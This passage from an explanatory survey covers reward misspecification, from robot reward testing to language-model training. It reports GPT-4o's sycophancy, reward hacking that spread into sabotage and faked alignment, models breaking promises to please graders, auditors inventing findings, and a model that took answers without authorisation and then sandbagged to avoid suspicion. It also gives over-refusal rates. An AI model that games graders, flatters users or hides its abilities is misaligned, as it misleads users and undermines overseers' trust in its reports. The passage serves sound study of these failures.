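Each of the two tests involves many checks, because it requires the robot's choice in every state. The tester also has to know her reward exactly, and the guarantee doesn't cover states missing from her list, such as the first puddle to appear in a yard. The guarantee also holds only if the robot is rational. No finite number of observed actions can verify an arbitrary policy. For example, a robot that errs at random 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks.

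When a tester can't state her reward function, Brown and colleagues first infer it from her preferences. In a driving simulator with a simulated tester, one six-question test classified every candidate reward function correctly. In a pilot with real human preferences, accuracy was 72%.

### Features that a demonstrator neglected

People may also leave a weight undetermined in a layout that could have revealed it, because they weren't paying attention to that feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. Their model gives each feature its own level of attention:

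P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where θᵢ is the weight of feature i and βᵢ is how consistently the person attends to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations, so an important feature that she ignored looks just like an unimportant one.

The method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. What counts as wide depends on the feature, so the system simulates policies that optimise the feature and others that don't, then compares the real demonstrations with both. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which features it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with those in mind. When it fits the reward, it gives the new demonstrations more influence over the features it asked about and the old ones more influence over the rest.

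With simulated demonstrators and four relevant features, this method recovered the reward faster than asking about random features whenever one feature had been neglected. Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. Explanations raised the normalised reward by an average of 0.021. It fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's current behaviour.

Most of that gain depends on how the system weighted the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the reward fell by 0.017 even with explanations. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. They argue that only an explanation justifies the weighting, because without one the system has no information about what the person was attending to. That is reasonable, but the explanations in the study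 always named the right feature, and a real system would sometimes name the wrong one. Explanations didn't measurably reduce the participants' workload, and five people preferred watching the robot while five preferred the explanation.

The method misses the worst cases of this problem, in which a feature can't vary in the layout. It treats high variation between demonstrations as a sign that a feature is underspecified, but demonstrations in a dry yard, for example, show no variation in puddles. The method finds what people neglected in the environments they saw, and someone still has to choose those environments.

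### When an answer is wrong

The discussion of wedges so far assumes that people answer correctly. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a method removes every reward that contradicts an answer, one false answer permanently removes the true reward. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the true reward has only a 36% chance of remaining after 20 answers.

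The loss can be hard to notice. Suppose the designer clicks the lawn route by mistake in the second yard, and the system concludes that the grass weight is above −6. She then correctly prefers a 20-step paved route to the same lawn crossing in another yard, which puts the weight below −3.5. The feasible set is now a narrow range, from −6 to −3.5, that is consistent with both answers but excludes the true weight of −50.

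Xie and colleagues collect answers in batches and assume that at most a certain share of each batch is false. If a batch has 10 answers and the share is 20%, they keep any reward that agrees with at least 8 of them. This keeps the true reward as long as the assumption holds, but it removes fewer wrong ones. The method also works for neural-network rewards, where the boundary between kept and removed rewards is curved. In simulated control tasks, it did about as well as earlier methods when the answers were correct and much better when many were false.

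Probabilistic methods lower a candidate's probability instead of deleting it, but the usual model, Bradley-Terry, can lower it almost to zero. Under this model, the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as the gap in reward grows. With a grass weight of −50, the paved route in the second yard beats the lawn by 176 points, so the designer's slip has a probability of about e⁻¹⁷⁶. She would have to answer the same question correctly 15 times to restore −50 to its earlier probability relative to −3. If the model instead assumed a 5% chance of a slip regardless of the reward gap, one correct answer would be enough. Real slips of the mouse probably fit this fixed-rate model better than Bradley-Terry.

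An answer may also look wrong because the robot lacks a feature. Suppose it measures only steps and grass, and the designer prefers the 12-step dry route to the 8-step one through the puddle. To that robot, her answer implies that extra steps do no harm. Combined with her earlier answers, this forces the step weight to zero, so the robot ignores how long a delivery takes. A method that tolerates errors would avoid that conclusion by treating her answer as a mistake, but it would also discard the only evidence that puddles matter. Brown and colleagues point to newer techniques that let a robot detect when its features can't explain what a person says, so it can ask for the missing feature.

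## Language models whose reward passed the tests (2025 to 2026)

For a language model, the equivalent of a yard is a prompt or task together with its grader, which is whatever scores the response. Developers choose the prompts, tasks and graders used in training and testing. After release, people use the model for real and open-ended work, often with no grader.

The score can come from a reward model, a judge or a program. A reward model is a neural network that developers fit to people's comparisons of responses, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. A judge is another language model with instructions on what to look for. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer or run tests on the code. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts the number of environments used for training on multi-step tasks at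 about a million. No team could watch a model's behaviour in all of them, whereas the designer of the delivery robot watched it in a single test yard.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

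OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made this worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

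A weighted sum shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 8. Suppose also that each of three changes moves 15% of the total weight from the main signal to the ratings. (The figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.)

| Changes combined | Score of the frank answer | Score of the flattering answer |
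|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| One | 7.55 | 6.30 |
| Two | 7.10 | 6.60 |
| Three | 6.65 | 6.90 |

The flattering answer wins once the ratings have more than 40% of the weight. A team that tested each change by itself would see the frank answer win every time.

The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It gave the good test results more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the model.

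Unlike the delivery robot's test yard, the A/B test took place in the deployment environment, with real users. But OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the ratings were also part of the new reward. A test that shares a measure with the reward will tend to share its faults. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person may like a flattering answer today but be worse off a month later for having followed it.

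The deployment environment had also changed. People were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year before. Flattery does more harm when someone asks about stopping a medicine than when they ask about a birthday poem.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

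Neither of these emergency measures corrected the reward. OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, and problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch even if the A/B results are good. OpenAI promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some releases. These changes would probably catch another sycophantic model, but catching the next unexpected fault depends more on OpenAI's willingness to take testers' vague complaints seriously.

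### Exploits that spread to other behaviour

The GPT-4o update made a model too agreeable, but training against a faulty grader can have wider effects. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in coding environments from the company's production training. They gave a model information about how to exploit graders, then trained it in environments they knew to be exploitable, where it learned to pass the checks without completing the tasks.

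The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code. The researchers had supplied the information and picked the environments, so the study shows that misbehavior can spread in this way but does not measure how often it does so in ordinary training.

Safety training on chat-style prompts, the usual repair, made the model behave well in chat-style tests. But the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks, because the safety training prompts were too narrow. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the exploits from the start.

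A third remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model in its training instructions that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The model still learns the exploits, but using them no longer defies its instructions, and the other misbehaviour mostly does not appear. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this a partial remedy, since later work found that it can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

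### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

One explanation for the spread is that training teaches a model to seek the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a model can exploit one kind of test out of habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker behaves well whenever it expects good behaviour to score well.

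Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Asking a model in the prompt doesn't settle whether it seeks reward, because some models recognised such a question as a test and sided with the user, expecting a grader to reward that. A model's written reasoning is also incomplete evidence. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to please them in 39% to 42%.

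The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. The procedure, which they also describe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, has three steps:

1. Choose two incompatible behaviours, such as two ways of writing a loop in code.
2. Train one copy of the model on invented articles and papers according to which graders reward the first behaviour and OpenAI's leaders prefer the second. Train another copy on articles with the preferences swapped.
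3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the first behaviour, f.

The result is

grader gap = rate of f (grader rewards f, leaders prefer the opposite) − rate of f (grader rewards the opposite, leaders prefer f).

Articles about a behaviour may make it more common just by mentioning it. Both sets of articles mention it, so subtracting one result from the other cancels much of that effect. The articles set the grader against another authority because, if they covered only the grader, a model might infer that users want the same thing and be trying to please users instead.

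Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one o3 training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turns out to require it.

| Stage of training | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
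|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about its grader. The 87% was close to that version's rate before it had read any articles, so the change in its behaviour came from the articles about graders that reward honesty. Across 14 coding tests with harmless differences in style, the gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during the run, though more strongly in some tests than in others. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

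To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, each model showed gaps in favour of the party it had been trained to please. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to exploit graders. One had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other's gap changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the exploits less strongly.

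These results are for unfinished models and may not hold for every developer's training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It was a course project on a single model, but it is still a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

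Højmark and colleagues summarise related findings from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that come with its models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected what it did. In a case from the card for Claude Mythos, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

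### Whether more varied training helps

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels corrected much of the agent's wrong goal. The equivalent for language models would be to train on more kinds of tasks, but Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking. An agent that runs to the right-hand wall loses reward when the coin is elsewhere, but a model that works out what each grader rewards loses no reward when developers add another task, because it can work out what the new grader rewards too.

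More varied training could even make the problem worse by making reward-seeking more likely to emerge, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* supports with a toy mathematical model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to dominate, and the amount needed follows roughly a power law in its initial frequency.

In an invented example of this mechanism, a model picks among three strategies in proportion to their weights. Its usual behaviour starts with a weight of 1, a trick that works in only one environment starts at 0.01, and reasoning about the grader, which works in every environment, starts at 0.0001. A strategy's weight doubles after every 100 episodes in which it can earn reward, and the model trains for 2,000 episodes.

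| Training | Weight of each trick | Weight of reasoning about the grader | How often the model reasons about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 episodes in one environment | 10,486 | 105 | 1% |
| 200 episodes in each of ten environments | 0.04 | 105 | 99% |

With ten environments, each trick gets only two doublings, while the general strategy still gets twenty. The example assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over completely to the others. If it didn't, the general strategy would have no advantage.

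But doing what the user intended is also a general strategy. It earns full reward wherever the grader is sound, so variety should favour it just as much, and it may well start out more common than reasoning about graders. The two strategies earn different rewards only where a grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, and there the reward-seeker earns more. If 1% of a million graders were faulty in this way, 10,000 environments would push the model towards reward-seeking. Variety therefore seems likely to help against narrow tricks, but its effect on reward-seeking should depend heavily on how many of the added graders are faulty. Testing such arguments requires measurements, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

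Experiments on varied training for good behaviour are encouraging but inconclusive. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI study that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios. The trained GPT-OSS-20B did better on subjects left out of training and on general alignment tests, and it was better at resisting prompts that pushed it into a harmful role. Other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect this is because their training data were not good enough and newer models had less room to improve. A reward-seeker could also do well on alignment tests, since those tests have graders too, so measuring the grader gap before and after such training would be more informative.

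### Repairing graders and training data

If faulty graders separate the two strategies, finding and fixing those graders helps more than adding environments. The usual repair is a loop in which developers monitor how people use the model, collect examples of the failure, ask people to compare better and worse responses, refit the reward model and retrain the language model. To correct a reward that favors flattery, developers must include comparisons between flattering and frank answers. Since a learned reward can fail when a new model trains on it, they have to test the retrained model as well as the reward.

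Sometimes a reward fails because of the form of the question put to the grader. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first grader scored each investigation by how concerning its findings were, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. The second grader rewarded it on cases where the researchers had planted a hidden behaviour, and it learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This was harder to exploit, but the training also had to include harmless models to stop the auditor from raising false alarms. With half of the training aimed at avoiding false alarms, a small model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

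AI systems can now do some of this repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each trial took about half an hour on one processor. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long automated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

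Those strong results come from held-out tests, which many of the reward repairs in robotics lacked. But each agent needs benchmarks for the failure it is working on. OpenAI's release process had no measure of sycophancy in April 2025, so an automated researcher guided by that process would have had no sycophancy score to improve.

Deleting the bad examples from training data is simpler but often doesn't work. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied fine-tuning in which a model learns to imitate responses written by another model, the teacher. For two unwanted behaviours in Gemini, they found small sets of prompts that they could drop from the data without removing the behaviour, though having a different teacher answer the same prompts did remove it. They don't yet know which features of the remaining data pass on the behaviour. A developer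 who filters the data therefore has to test the model again, even if the filter caught every obvious example.

### Removing the hacked part of a reward

*IR³* offers a way to correct a learned reward without discarding it. After recovering a reward by comparing a model's responses from before and after training, the method splits each response's score into contributions from many features:

R = Σ ωᵢ fᵢ + c,

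where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present, ωᵢ is its weight and c is a constant. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features, finds the features automatically. The final step of the reward network is linear, which is why the contributions simply add up.

To find the faulty features, the method needs a small set of responses that people have already identified as hacked. For each feature it calculates

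Hᵢ = (average contribution in hacked responses − usual average) / usual standard deviation

and flags the feature if it raises the reward of hacked responses and Hᵢ is above 2. Suppose padding usually contributes 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and contributes 1.1 in hacked responses. Its score is 3, so the method flags it. A feature for useful advice might contribute 2.0 in hacked responses, but if it usually contributes 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is only 0.4 and it stays. The flagged features form R_hack and the others form R_clean. The model then trains further, either on R_clean alone or on R_clean − η · R_hack, where η sets how heavily to penalise the flagged features.

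The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from 2023. They used known reward models as the true reward so they could check the recovered reward against it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.81 to 0.89 for five reward models. The recovered rewards also worked in a fresh training run, where new models trained on them won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals.

The repair itself gave these results in two of the three tests, one in which the model over-optimised a proxy and one in which it refused too many requests:

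| Training | Proxy reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Best earlier method | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| *IR³*, flagged features left out | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| *IR³*, flagged features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

In the third test, on padding, the penalty reduced the share of responses that were both longer and worse than the alternative from 42% to 16%. The same procedure worked for all three faults, whereas a ban on long answers would have dealt only with padding.

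The method needs roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples, so someone must already know what the exploit looks like. OpenAI could have collected such examples after a weekend of complaints about GPT-4o, but probably not before the release. The method also works only on features the reward model already contains, so it can remove a reward for padding or flattery but can't add a penalty for a harm the model never learned to detect.
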